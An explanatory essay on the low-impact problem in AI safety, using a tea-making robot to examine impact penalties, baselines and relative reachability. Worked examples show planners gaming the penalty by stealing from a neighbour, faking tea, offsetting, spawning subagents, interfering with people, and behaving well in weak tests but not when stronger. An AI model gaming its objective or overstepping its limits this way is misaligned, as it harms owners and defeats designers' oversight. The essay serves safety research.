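# Making tea while changing nothing else: how a capable planner could game the instruction

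## What does it mean to ask for tea and an otherwise unchanged world?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change to the environment that a task did not require. The problem of side effects is how to get an AI system to do its job without causing harmful ones. A stock example is a household robot that smashes a vase while bringing its owner a cup of tea, because the owner said nothing about vases. One natural fix is to ask the robot to "make the tea and leave the rest of the world as it was". Researchers study the second half of this request as the problem of low impact, and they have found it much harder to specify than the first.

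In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to score well on a formal objective, which may differ from what its designers wanted. A planner is an agent that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting. Neither needs to have wishes of its own. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) described such a program as a scoring function, a routine that predicts the expected score of any given action, and a search that spends some time looking through the actions and outputs one with a relatively high expected score. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the search "sorta-argmax", since a real system rarely has time to evaluate every action.

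### Where the example comes from

The tea robot is an example from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He used it to explain a puzzle about off switches in *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017), a video for the channel Computerphile. In a later Computerphile video, whose subtitles VoiceTube reproduces, he used it to illustrate side effects in general. The robot makes the tea but also does things nobody wanted in the process, such as running over a baby. In a 2021 version, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the designers have managed to define a cup of tea and specify that it should end up on the desk, but the robot knocks over a vase on a narrow plinth because they never specified that they cared about the vase. A few minutes later Miles switched to an example about a company's bank balance, remarking that any specific example of this kind sounds silly.

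Miles's robot is not told to leave everything else alone. The closest precursor to that half of the request is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In the abstract of a May 2016 talk at Stanford, he asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". By MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the task had grown to making two strawberries identical down to the cellular level, though not the molecular one. Yudkowsky chose it because it would force the system to invent new biotechnology while raising no deep moral question. He guessed that getting the strawberries onto the plate without wrecking everything else was 90% of the work of making an advanced AI safe, if not 99%. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field,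 Naiff and Goel (2023) give a version that ends with "and do nothing else" and describe low-impact research as the study of that clause.

Making tea is far easier than duplicating strawberries, which limits what the example can prove. A machine of modest ability can make tea while a person watches, but duplicating strawberries would require new biotechnology, and nobody could follow its invention step by step. The tea example is useful for showing what is wrong with the wording of the request, while the strawberry example adds the problem of a system whose plans its owner cannot check.

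In the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" episode of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring after the cauldron overflows. Soares told Nautilus that he found this a much better picture of AI going wrong than the Terminator films, because the broom goes wrong by carrying out its task too well rather than by rebelling.

### Why no plan satisfies the request literally

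Making tea uses up leaves and water and dirties a cup. Heating a quarter of a litre of water from room temperature to boiling takes about 84 kilojoules, nearly all of which ends up warming the kitchen. Whoever drinks the tea also notices that it has arrived. The owner does not mind most of these changes and wants the last one. Even tea conjured out of nothing would break the rule, because the full cup on the desk is itself a change.

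Forbidding every change except the cup of tea itself does not help either. In his Stanford talk, which appears in abridged form as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky pointed out that every particle an agent moves affects every other particle in its future light cone, which is everything a signal travelling at the speed of light could later reach. He said that his own hand was pulling on the Moon as he spoke, and put the Moon's acceleration at roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Newton's formula gives something nearer 10⁻²⁸ for a half-kilogram hand, but the argument works with either figure. A rule that checks only whether something changed therefore cannot distinguish making tea from demolishing the kitchen.

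Naiff and Goel also observe that any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, mostly in insignificant ways. They conclude that a meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes people care about. A human servant knows without thinking about it that warming the air is fine, breaking a vase is not, and the tea must not be kept secret. An agent has only its objective to go by, so someone has to specify these distinctions in the objective.

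The strawberry version has the same defect. The atoms for the strawberries must come from somewhere, and the research done beforehand uses electricity. A workable reading would be that people stock a room with supplies and the system has no large effect outside that room. This is probably close to what most people take the phrase to mean, but "large" still has to be defined.

### The vases that nobody listed

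If the request is impossible as worded, the designers could instead list what they want left alone, but they would probably miss things. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with an office-cleaning robot. Their example comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns its behaviour from numerical rewards. Suppose the robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and there are more such disruptions than any designer is likely to think of in advance.

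According to Amodei and colleagues, an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. In a passage that Soares quotes, Stuart Russell states more formally that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Miles said on Clearer Thinking that if the objective protects the 20 things that matter most to you, the system can still sacrifice the 21st.

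Side effects could be treated as peculiar to each task and left to each designer, but Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to try a general instruction such as "and change nothing else". First, very different jobs can have similar side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. Second, an unplanned change will tend to make things worse, because the room may already be how people want it, down to where somebody put the vase.

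That second reason holds on average but has clear exceptions, since some side effects are welcome. Amodei and colleagues grant this. They ultimately want to avoid harming the interests of others, and they treat "few side effects" as a stand-in for that goal. The stand-in is attractive because it might be simple enough to write down, while a full account of human interests is not.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first suggests penalising "change to the environment". The penalty should make the agent prefer ways of reaching its goal that have the fewest side effects, not stop it from having any impact. Alternatively, the designer could give the agent a limited "budget" of impact. How to define "change to the environment" formally remains an open problem. The paper also suggests that a system might learn such a penalty by training on many tasks, and that a designer might penalise an agent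 for merely being in a position to do damage, as when a robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics with no plan to use it there. For a first experiment, it proposes a toy world in which the agent has to move a block past many vases that its reward does not mention, with a new random layout each round so that the agent cannot memorise one. The paper presents none of this as a replacement for extensive testing or careful thought about each deployed system.

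### Forbidding change and putting a price on it

A designer can build the request for an otherwise unchanged world into an objective as either a hard constraint or a penalty. A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it, however good the plan is otherwise, while a penalty keeps every plan available but lowers the scores of those that change more.

If "change nothing" is a hard constraint, it rules out every plan that produces tea. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, has a similar problem. Every order carries some tiny probability of harm to somebody, so a robot that put this law strictly first would never get round to obeying an order. Yudkowsky makes this point in the conversation with Harris that MIRI published, and explains the problem by saying that decision theory "requires quantitative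 weights on your goals". The hard constraint also gives no help in choosing among plans that yield tea, because a plan that slightly warms the kitchen and one that sets it on fire both violate it.

The penalty does rank them. In its general form it reads:

score = task reward − λ × deviation from baseline

The task reward is what the agent gets for the tea. The baseline is the state of the world to which we compare the actual state, such as the kitchen when the robot started. The deviation measure is the rule that expresses the difference between the two as a number, and the penalty weight, λ, sets how much that number counts against the reward. Naiff and Goel stress that choosing the baseline and choosing the deviation measure are separate problems, and neither has an obvious solution. Amodei and colleagues already note that an agent with the starting state as its baseline would resist changes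 made by people and nature as well as its own.

Under the objective of Yudkowsky's broom in MIRI's transcript, an outcome scores 1 minus its impact if the cauldron is full and 0 minus its impact if the cauldron is empty. This is the formula above with a task reward of 1 or 0 and the weight folded into the impact term. Filling the cauldron then scores higher than leaving it empty only if it adds less than 1 to the impact. That depends entirely on the units used to measure impact, which the task doesn't specify.

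This makes λ awkward to set. Suppose that standing still yields no reward and no deviation, so it scores 0. A plan for tea scores higher only if its reward is larger than λ times its deviation. If λ is so high that even the least disruptive way of making tea fails this test, the robot stays where it is. With a lower λ, the robot makes tea, but it may also break the vase. If the reward is a little higher when the tea arrives sooner, the robot will go through the vase whenever the extra reward from saving time exceeds λ times the deviation added by breaking it. A penalty therefore never rules out breaking the vase, and the designer has to hope that no plan gains enough reward from doing so to outweigh the penalty.

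An impact budget is a method between the hard constraint and the penalty, in which the agent maximises the task reward while keeping total deviation under a fixed limit. If the limit is below the least deviation that making tea requires, the agent makes no tea, as under the hard constraint. If the limit is higher, the agent has no reason to leave the remainder unused. When the limit allows for both the tea and one broken vase, a robot that gains a second by breaking the vase will break it. The penalty lowers the agent's score for every bit of deviation, which is a reason to prefer it, though it doesn't guarantee that total change stays under a known limit.

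### When the score and the intention come apart

Experience with other objectives gives reason to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that a low deviation means a careful robot. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped it over instead, which put the bottom face on top and collected the reward.

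Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, since the learning algorithm did its job. A fuller objective would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Whoever writes an objective can easily miss a condition like these, which leaves room for a degenerate plan, one that scores well only because of a gap in how the objective was written.

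Side effects and specification gaming are different failures. The robot that breaks the vase has made the tea but caused damage that its objective doesn't cover, whereas the arm that flips the block has not done its task. The impact penalty addresses side effects by adding a term to the objective, and an agent can game that term like any other. A tea robot can keep its deviation low by walking round the vase. If the deviation measure registers only whether a vase of the right shape is standing on the plinth, the robot can also break the vase and put another one in its place.

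## Why would a capable planner prefer a degenerate plan?

A planner will choose a degenerate plan whenever that plan scores higher than the one the designers intended, even if it takes more work and does more damage. An impact penalty can cause this, because keeping a change out of the measurement lowers the penalty just as much as avoiding the change. The following example uses invented numbers to show when this happens.

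### A scored example

Suppose a cup of tea on the desk is worth 10 points and the penalty counts changes to a fixed list of things in the owner's flat. Making tea normally changes five things on the list: the leaves in the caddy, the water in the filter jug, the milk in the fridge, the reading on the electricity meter and the position of one cup. With a penalty weight of λ per change, making tea this way scores 10 − 5λ, and doing nothing scores 0.

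The robot could also carry the cup next door while the neighbour is out and use her leaves, water, milk and electricity. Nothing in her flat is on the list, so the only tracked change is the position of the cup. The extra effort takes 3 points off, so the plan scores 7 − λ. The plan involves theft and changes at least as much of the world as making tea the ordinary way.

Ordinary tea scores highest when 10 − 5λ is greater than 7 − λ, that is, when λ is below 0.75. The neighbour's tea scores highest when λ is between 0.75 and 7, and standing still scores highest above 7. A weaker planner that never considers going next door compares ordinary tea only with doing nothing, so it makes ordinary tea for any λ up to 2.

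| λ | Ordinary tea | Neighbour's tea | Doing nothing | Weak planner picks | Strong planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 | ordinary tea | ordinary tea |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | ordinary tea | neighbour's tea |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0 | ordinary tea | neighbour's tea |
| 5 | −15 | 2 | 0 | nothing | neighbour's tea |
| 8 | −30 | −1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |

Going next door lowers the strong planner's score by 3 points and gains nothing, so the planner would have no reason to do it without a penalty. When the penalty is added, the detour avoids four tracked changes and therefore a deduction of 4λ, which is more than 3 once λ passes 0.75.

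In general, some weight will make the degenerate plan the best one if the share of the reward it gives up is smaller than the share of the measured change it avoids. Here the robot gives up 30% of the reward and avoids 80% of the measured change. If the detour reduced the reward by 8 points or more, no weight would make the degenerate plan the best one.

### Tuning the weight on a weak planner

Designers have no formula for λ, so an obvious method is to start with a prohibitively high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest roughly this in *Conservative Agency*, after experiments in small grid worlds where they penalised agents for changing their own ability to pursue other goals. With λ above 1, the agent never reached its goal square, because reaching it scored 1 − λ. In a world where the agent could push a crate irretrievably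 into a corner, side effects began to appear at small values of λ. Lowering λ only until the agent works should therefore reduce the risk of deploying an agent that causes too many side effects.

That is sensible advice if the agent in the test can find the same plans as the agent in use. In the tea example, the weak planner stands still until its designers lower λ below 2, and then it makes tea in the ordinary way. If they settle on 1.9 and then install the strong planner with the same weight, it goes next door, because that plan scores 5.1 and ordinary tea scores 0.5. The grid worlds could hardly have revealed this kind of problem, since an agent there had five possible actions and at most 20 steps.

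Tuning the strong planner directly doesn't help much either. As λ falls from a high value, the robot does nothing until just below 7, where it starts to steal. It makes ordinary tea only below 0.75, and by then the penalty is so small that it will break a tracked vase to gain one point. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) foresaw this kind of trouble for an objective of the same form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine designers lowering the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, until the next step takes it straight to dangerous behaviour. They add that there may be no safe setting, because people might report and discuss any action by the AI, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI. The AI would then have to either do nothing or have a large impact.

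Experiments with other flawed objectives give the worry some support. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared the proxy reward that agents were trained on with the true reward, which measured what the designers wanted. Larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and the drop in true reward was sometimes sudden. With longer training, the two rewards rose together at first and then diverged. When agents could act more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the fall. The study did not test impact penalties, so its evidence is by analogy, but the results are what one would expect if stronger agents find plans that weaker ones miss.

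### Three ways to get tea from nothing

Going next door is one way to get tea onto the desk with almost no recorded effect on the world. Such ways can be divided into three kinds, though this grouping is only a convenience for the tea case and not standard terminology.

The robot can take its supplies from outside the measure. That can mean from another place, such as next door; from a later time, if the measurement stops at noon and the consequences arrive in the evening; or from another machine, if the measure covers only what the robot does itself. *Edge instantiation* gives an example of the last case. It is a page on Arbital, a reference site whose pages on AI alignment were largely Yudkowsky's work. In the example, the designers of the enchanted broom try to prevent a flood by forbidding it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The broom uses its 50 kilograms to build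 subagents, which build further agents, and these flood the workplace.

The planner could also make something that passes the test for tea without being tea. If a camera checks for a brown liquid in a cup, cold water with food colouring would pass. Krakovna and colleagues compare this kind of behaviour to a student copying homework answers. A planner might fake tea even without an impact penalty, but the penalty makes the fake more attractive because real tea uses up more things. If the coloured water earns the full 10 points and changes only two things on the list, it scores 10 − 2λ, which is higher than ordinary tea's score at every weight λ above zero.

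Finally, the robot can make real tea from the owner's supplies and reverse the changes afterwards. If it gets its reward when the cup arrives and the changes are measured an hour later, it can pour the tea away and top up the caddy in between. Turner and colleagues saw a version of this, known as offsetting, when some of their agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt to break. Reversal is not always bad, since washing up the cup is also a reversal.

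### Why the highest score tends to go to a strange plan

The neighbour's tea might look like a contrived exception, but there are general reasons to expect plans like it.

One is that the planner may consider options that its designers did not. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who compares the policies she can think of, finds that the one with the highest expected score U is also good by her own standard V, and concludes that an AI maximising U will do good. Call her policy π₁. The AI searches a larger set, which contains a policy π₀ with

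E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁],

where E[U | π] is the score to expect from following π. If π₀ does much worse by V, the programmer has built something she did not want. With λ at 1, ordinary tea is π₁ with a score of 5, and the neighbour's tea is π₀ with a score of 6.

Arbital gives a real example of the oversight. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise improvements in how well it compresses its sensory data, which he expected to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would instead build a device that encrypted a monotonous stream of ones and zeros and later revealed the key. The stream would look random and hardly compress until the key was revealed, then shrink to almost nothing, so the AI would record an enormous gain without learning anything about the world. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that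 people may miss such options because they think first of the ones they would like. Someone asked for ways to produce smiles, for example, thinks first of making people happy.

Edge instantiation is a stronger claim, about where the overlooked option tends to be. According to Arbital, most objectives that people might write down are maximized at an extreme that looks weird to them. When Bill Hibbard suggested that AIs should learn to make humans smile, Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. The faces are tiny because more of them fit when each is smaller, and the objective doesn't specify a size, which makes size one of Russell's unconstrained variables.

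In the tea example, the penalty pushes tracked changes towards zero but does not limit untracked ones. Changes next door are untracked, so the robot incurs the same penalty for emptying the neighbour's caddy as for taking a single spoonful. If emptying it is slightly quicker, the robot will empty it.

If designers forbid a strange plan, the next-best one is often a close relative that the ban fails to cover, called the nearest unblocked neighbour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it starts to research an unlisted one. Later patches lead it to consider a separate machine that administers the heroin, then paying people to administer it, then an advertising campaign. After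 one more patch it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes clever enough to think of altering brains directly.

The tea example shows why a single ban achieves so little. Suppose the designers add the neighbour's flat to the list, and getting tea from the flat upstairs takes 3.2 points of effort instead of 3. Tea from upstairs scores 6.8 − λ and beats ordinary tea once λ passes 0.8, so the ban raises the threshold by only 0.05, from 0.75. A LessWrong post, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, warns that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the original, and looks at how to write "semi-general" patches instead of specific ones.

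The last of these ideas, context change, concerns testing. Arbital's *Context disaster* responds to an objection from the philosopher John Danaher, that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is friendly before anyone releases it. Drawing balls from one barrel supports conclusions about further draws from that barrel, but a different barrel may have different contents. A context change occurs when the policy an AI ranks highest in a narrow set of options is better, by human standards, than never running the AI, but the one it ranks highest in a wider set is worse, although its objective is the same both times. A more capable system might also behave well during tests on purpose, but the tea robot can pass them without doing so. At λ = 1.9, it passes every test when its planning ability is weak, then steals when that ability is strong.

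### What the argument assumes

This causes harm only if the measure has a gap, the planner finds it, and nothing else in the objective makes the resulting plan unattractive, none of which is guaranteed.

Some gap is almost unavoidable in an open environment, because a usable measure has to ignore most changes and the designers may ignore the wrong ones. In a small enough world, they can check whether they have. Arbital uses the example of noughts and crosses, where if a player must avoid the centre, anyone can go through the other squares and confirm that none is strategically almost equivalent to it. A tea machine bolted to a worktop, with one kettle and one caddy within reach, is not much more complicated than that, but a walking robot with a door key and an internet connection is. Even with the robot, a gap does harm only if the planner loses little enough by using it, relative to the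 penalty it avoids.

Whether the planner finds the gap depends partly on its ability, but the evidence is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much worse coding agents do on held-out tests than on the tests they can optimise for, and found that the difference was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. This is evidence against a simple rule that more capable systems game their objectives more. It is less reassuring about tea, because the tea robot loses points by making ordinary tea, whereas a coding agent can do the job properly and still pass the visible tests.

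It also matters whether anyone will build a planner like this. In a comment on the nearest-unblocked page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called it unlikely that people will ever build systems that maximise something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the approach looks "totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to work on designs that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. The page's author bet in reply that those designs, once worked out in detail, would also maximise something over a rich set of options. The tea arithmetic can't settle this disagreement because it is about future engineering.

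The assumption that nothing else in the objective rules the plan out is the easiest to challenge. A 10-point penalty for theft would stop the robot from stealing from next door. But the robot might then persuade the neighbour to make the tea and bring it round, which isn't theft and may change the listed items just as little. An objective that penalised everything people object to would rule out such plans, but it would also make the impact penalty redundant.

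A system clever enough to find these plans would probably also understand what its owner meant. Arbital explicitly assumes that this understanding is not enough to prevent the system from choosing such a plan, based on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high ability can go with almost any goal. A planner that knows its owner would object still ranks plans by score, and the objection lowers the score only if someone has designed the scoring to include it.

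### The case for targeted constraints

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still think it proves little. Even if every new rule has a loophole, each added constraint can make the remaining harmful plans harder to carry out. The designers don't need a perfect rule, only one that makes every harmful plan score worse than making tea the ordinary way. On this view, patching is ordinary debugging and could eventually succeed.

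In the scored example, suppose the designers extend the list until the neighbour's tea changes four tracked things, while ordinary tea still changes five. The degenerate plan now scores 7 − 4λ. It beats ordinary tea only when λ is above 3, and at such weights both plans score less than doing nothing, so the robot never goes next door even though the list still has a gap. Armstrong and Levinstein make the related point that, with very long lists of variables, a harmful plan should get harder to find fairly rapidly as the list grows, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

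The sceptic can also add constraints meant to remove the robot's reasons for an ambitious plan. The robot might earn points only for one cup, made within ten minutes for less than a pound, and lose them all if anyone gets hurt. It would then gain nothing from a second cup, so it would have no use for a tea plantation. The limits also support one another, since getting round the spending limit may take far longer than ten minutes.

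In Arbital's reply to the limit on quantity, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The broom can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. This shows that capping the reward does not by itself cap effort, but the argument is weak in the tea case. Raising the chance of tea by that amount is worth only 0.009 points out of 10, and almost any penalty for effort would outweigh it. The example works only if the agent can copy itself with almost no effort.

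A better reply is that a plan's difficulty depends on who carries it out. With the longer list, the neighbour's tea never wins if the detour takes 3 points off its score. If a more skilled planner loses only 1 point on the detour, the plan scores 9 − 4λ and wins for λ between 1 and 2.25. The constraints gave the designers a margin of safety that the planner's greater skill removed. Tight limits also hinder large tasks. Ten minutes and a pound are enough to make a cup of tea but not to duplicate a strawberry.

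The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument about tea. The designers know roughly what the robot can do, and they can set the penalty for theft higher than what it saves. For the strawberries, they would have to estimate the penalty for plans that nobody has thought of, so they could not tell how much margin they had. Armstrong and Levinstein say of their own proposal that repeated patching ends when people can no longer think of reasons why an idea is unsafe, which may happen well before the idea is safe.

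## Unchanged compared with what?

The scored example left out the baseline, which is what the robot compares the flat with when it counts changes. Researchers have mostly worked with three baselines, and a planner can exploit each of them. The starting-state baseline is the world at the moment the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

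### The kitchen as the robot found it

Suppose the owner switches the robot on at eight o'clock, with half a pint of milk in the fridge, and at five past her flatmate pours the milk over his cereal. If the baseline is the kitchen as it was at eight, the robot gets the same penalty for the missing milk as if it had poured the milk down the sink. It can avoid that penalty by hiding the carton before the flatmate gets up. This is interference, in which an agent prevents changes that people or natural processes would otherwise make.

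A robot with no orders has the same reason to interfere. If its whole score depends on how little the kitchen departs from its eight o'clock state, its best plan is to lock everyone out and keep the milk cold. Arbital's *low impact* page gives an extreme case, in which an agent freezes all the matter in the universe because doing so might minimize a naive impact measure. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who led much of the work on baselines, described a milder case in an interview for the podcast AXRP, where an agent with a reason to interfere might try to gain control of its surroundings to keep them stable and prevent people from using up options.

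Interference also occurs in experiments. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, trained agents in a grid world that runs on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent's task is to build patterns in marked cells or remove red ones. The boards also contain fragile green patterns worth no points, and some have "spawners", cells that keep producing yellow life at random. In some training runs, the agent lost λ points for every cell that changed from its starting state, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals, and regained them if it restored the cell.

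On the removal task with spawners, the agents did as follows:

| λ | Share of task done | Steps per level | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The damage scores run from 0 to about 1 and compare the board with what would have happened without the agent. Random variation alone gives the yellow patterns a score of about 0.1, so the agent with no penalty left them mostly alone. With λ at 0.5, the agent destroyed nearly all of them, because each new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting board. It still did most of its task, but it stayed on each level more than seven times as long. Wainwright and Eckersley note that agents incurred the penalty soon after the start of each level, which discouraged them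 from starting new levels. At λ = 1.5, the yellow patterns survived only because the agent did practically nothing.

The penalty did not always make things worse. When the task was to build patterns, damage to the yellow ones stayed near 0.1 for weights up to 1 and rose to 0.27 at 1.5. The penalty may have done more harm in the removal task because agents trained on it had already learned how to erase things. On boards without spawners, the penalty helped a little. At λ = 1 it reduced damage to green patterns in the removal task from 0.27 to 0.19, while the share of the task done fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The starting state is therefore a tolerable baseline for a room where only the robot changes anything, but in most kitchens other things change too.

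### The kitchen without the robot

With the inaction baseline, the robot has no reason to hide the milk. The flatmate eats his cereal whether or not the robot acts, so the empty carton adds nothing to the deviation. Doing nothing has zero deviation, so it is the best plan for a robot with no task, but problems arise when the robot has one.

An owner who gets her tea may feel more awake and answer an email she would otherwise have left. None of this happens in the kitchen without the robot, so it all counts as deviation. Suppose the delivered cup counts as one change, drinking it leads to three more, and λ is 1. If the robot earns its 10 points when the cup reaches the desk, it scores 6 if the owner drinks the tea and 9 if it keeps her from drinking it. It scores 10 if it can take the cup away and restore the kitchen completely before anyone measures the deviation, which is another case of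 offsetting. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) warned in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that the inaction baseline might lead an agent to restore the default outcome after reaching its goal, or to avoid pursuing the goal at all.

One example on Arbital is an AI that cures cancer with as little impact as possible. More people survive than would have without the AI, so it kills a corresponding number to keep the annual death statistics constant. This plan depends on both the baseline and how the AI measures deviation from it. If the measure tracked which people were alive instead of how many had died, each killing would add to the deviation. Letting the cured patients die in some other way might still produce less deviation than keeping them alive.

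The designers could try exempting the consequences of the finished task, so that the owner could drink her tea and the cancer patients could live. But *Low impact* describes an AI that is told to paint all cars pink and does so with self-replicating nanomachines. The exemption is meant to cover people noticing that their cars are pink, but it would also cover whatever the nanomachines do next. The designers want to allow the first and forbid the second. The obvious difference is that people are happy with the first and not the second, but an impact penalty was supposed to work without the designers having to specify what people are happy with.

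Another repair is to compare the real kitchen with an ideal one, in which the tea has appeared and nothing bad has happened. This is close to what the owner asked for. In *Low impact versus low side effects*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) points out that an agent can always reach the do-nothing baseline by doing nothing, but may be unable to get close to an ideal world. It then has to trade off different ways of falling short, and people may neither like nor understand its choices. In his example, an AI takes control of everybody's brains. It accepts the penalty for changing a few variables, such as the metal in people's heads, and then directs all human behaviour so that everything else stays near the baseline.

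The inaction baseline can also hide a real effect. Suppose the owner has two robots, and either will make the tea if the other doesn't. Each can reason that the tea would have arrived without it, so its own impact is close to zero. This is harmless when the job is making tea, but two machines could carry out a very disruptive plan in the same way, and each would still be counted as having almost no impact. *Low impact* credits Armstrong with noticing this problem first, and adds that an agent might even build its own backup.

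### Skipping only the latest action

Turner and colleagues used a baseline that removes the reason for offsetting by changing when the two kitchens diverge. At each step, the agent compares the current state with the one that would have followed if it had done nothing on its last turn but had otherwise acted as it did. When the robot puts the cup down, it gets its 10 points and loses some for the difference between a desk with tea and a desk without. One step later, both kitchens have tea on the desk, so taking the cup away now counts as a change and adds a penalty instead of reducing one.

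A direct comparison of the two states misses effects that take time. Suppose the robot lights the gas under the kettle and leaves. At that moment, the only difference between the two states is a small flame. By the time the kettle has boiled dry, the lit hob is already part of the baseline, so the kettle is ruined in both states and the robot is penalised only for the flame.

Inaction rollouts correct this by simulating what would follow from a given state if the robot did nothing from then on. When the robot is about to light the gas, it simulates one kitchen with the hob lit and one with the hob off, and it is penalized for the difference between the two futures. Only the first includes a ruined kettle, so the penalty applies while the robot can still decide not to light the gas. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens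 afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead compared them at every future step, giving later steps less weight.

The designer also has to define "doing nothing". On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driving agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the car leaves the road and the coffee spills anyway. A robot carrying a full teacup has the same problem if doing nothing means its motors go slack. "Keep following the road" would be a better default for the car, but it is hard to write a default that works for every task.

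### Relative reachability

Once the designers have a baseline, they still need a deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the three baselines and three measures to find out which choice caused which failure.

The simplest of the three, unreachability, scores how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as

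R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, called the undiscounted case, reachability is just the best chance of ever getting there. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline state, unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′).

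This measure works badly for any task that involves an irreversible step. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Tea has the same problem because steeping the leaves can't be undone. If the baseline is a kitchen with dry leaves, the undiscounted penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot pours the water. Breaking the vase, or a hundred vases, then adds nothing to the penalty. In an *AI Safety* blog post about the first version of the paper, Krakovna (2018) called this the "what the hell effect".

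Relative reachability, the measure that the paper proposes, looks at every state instead of just one:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty for each state is how much harder it is to reach now than it would be from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so they can't offset the penalties for other states.

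A kitchen with two vases, which the robot can break but not mend, has four possible states if we ignore everything else in it, since each vase is either whole or broken. The robot can reach all four from the untouched kitchen, but only two after breaking one vase and only one after breaking both. With γ = 1, the penalty is therefore 2/4 = 0.5 for one vase and 3/4 = 0.75 for two, whereas unreachability is 1 in both cases.

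Breaking the second vase adds half as much to the penalty as breaking the first, and the added penalty keeps halving with each further vase. A robot that has broken five would have a penalty of 0.97, so breaking any number of others could add at most another 0.03. Relative reachability is therefore much less sensitive to further damage than to the first few breakages, at least when every state has equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback.

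The third measure, attainable utility, is the one that Turner and colleagues used, based on the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

The experiments used small grid worlds and a simple learning agent that kept a table of the value of each action in each state and trained for 10,000 rounds. Krakovna and colleagues gave each world a hidden performance score, which the agent never saw, to represent what the designers really wanted. For each combination of measure and baseline, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best hidden score. A failure therefore means the agent misbehaved even at the best of these weights. A pass is weaker evidence, because designers in a real kitchen would have no hidden score to tune against.

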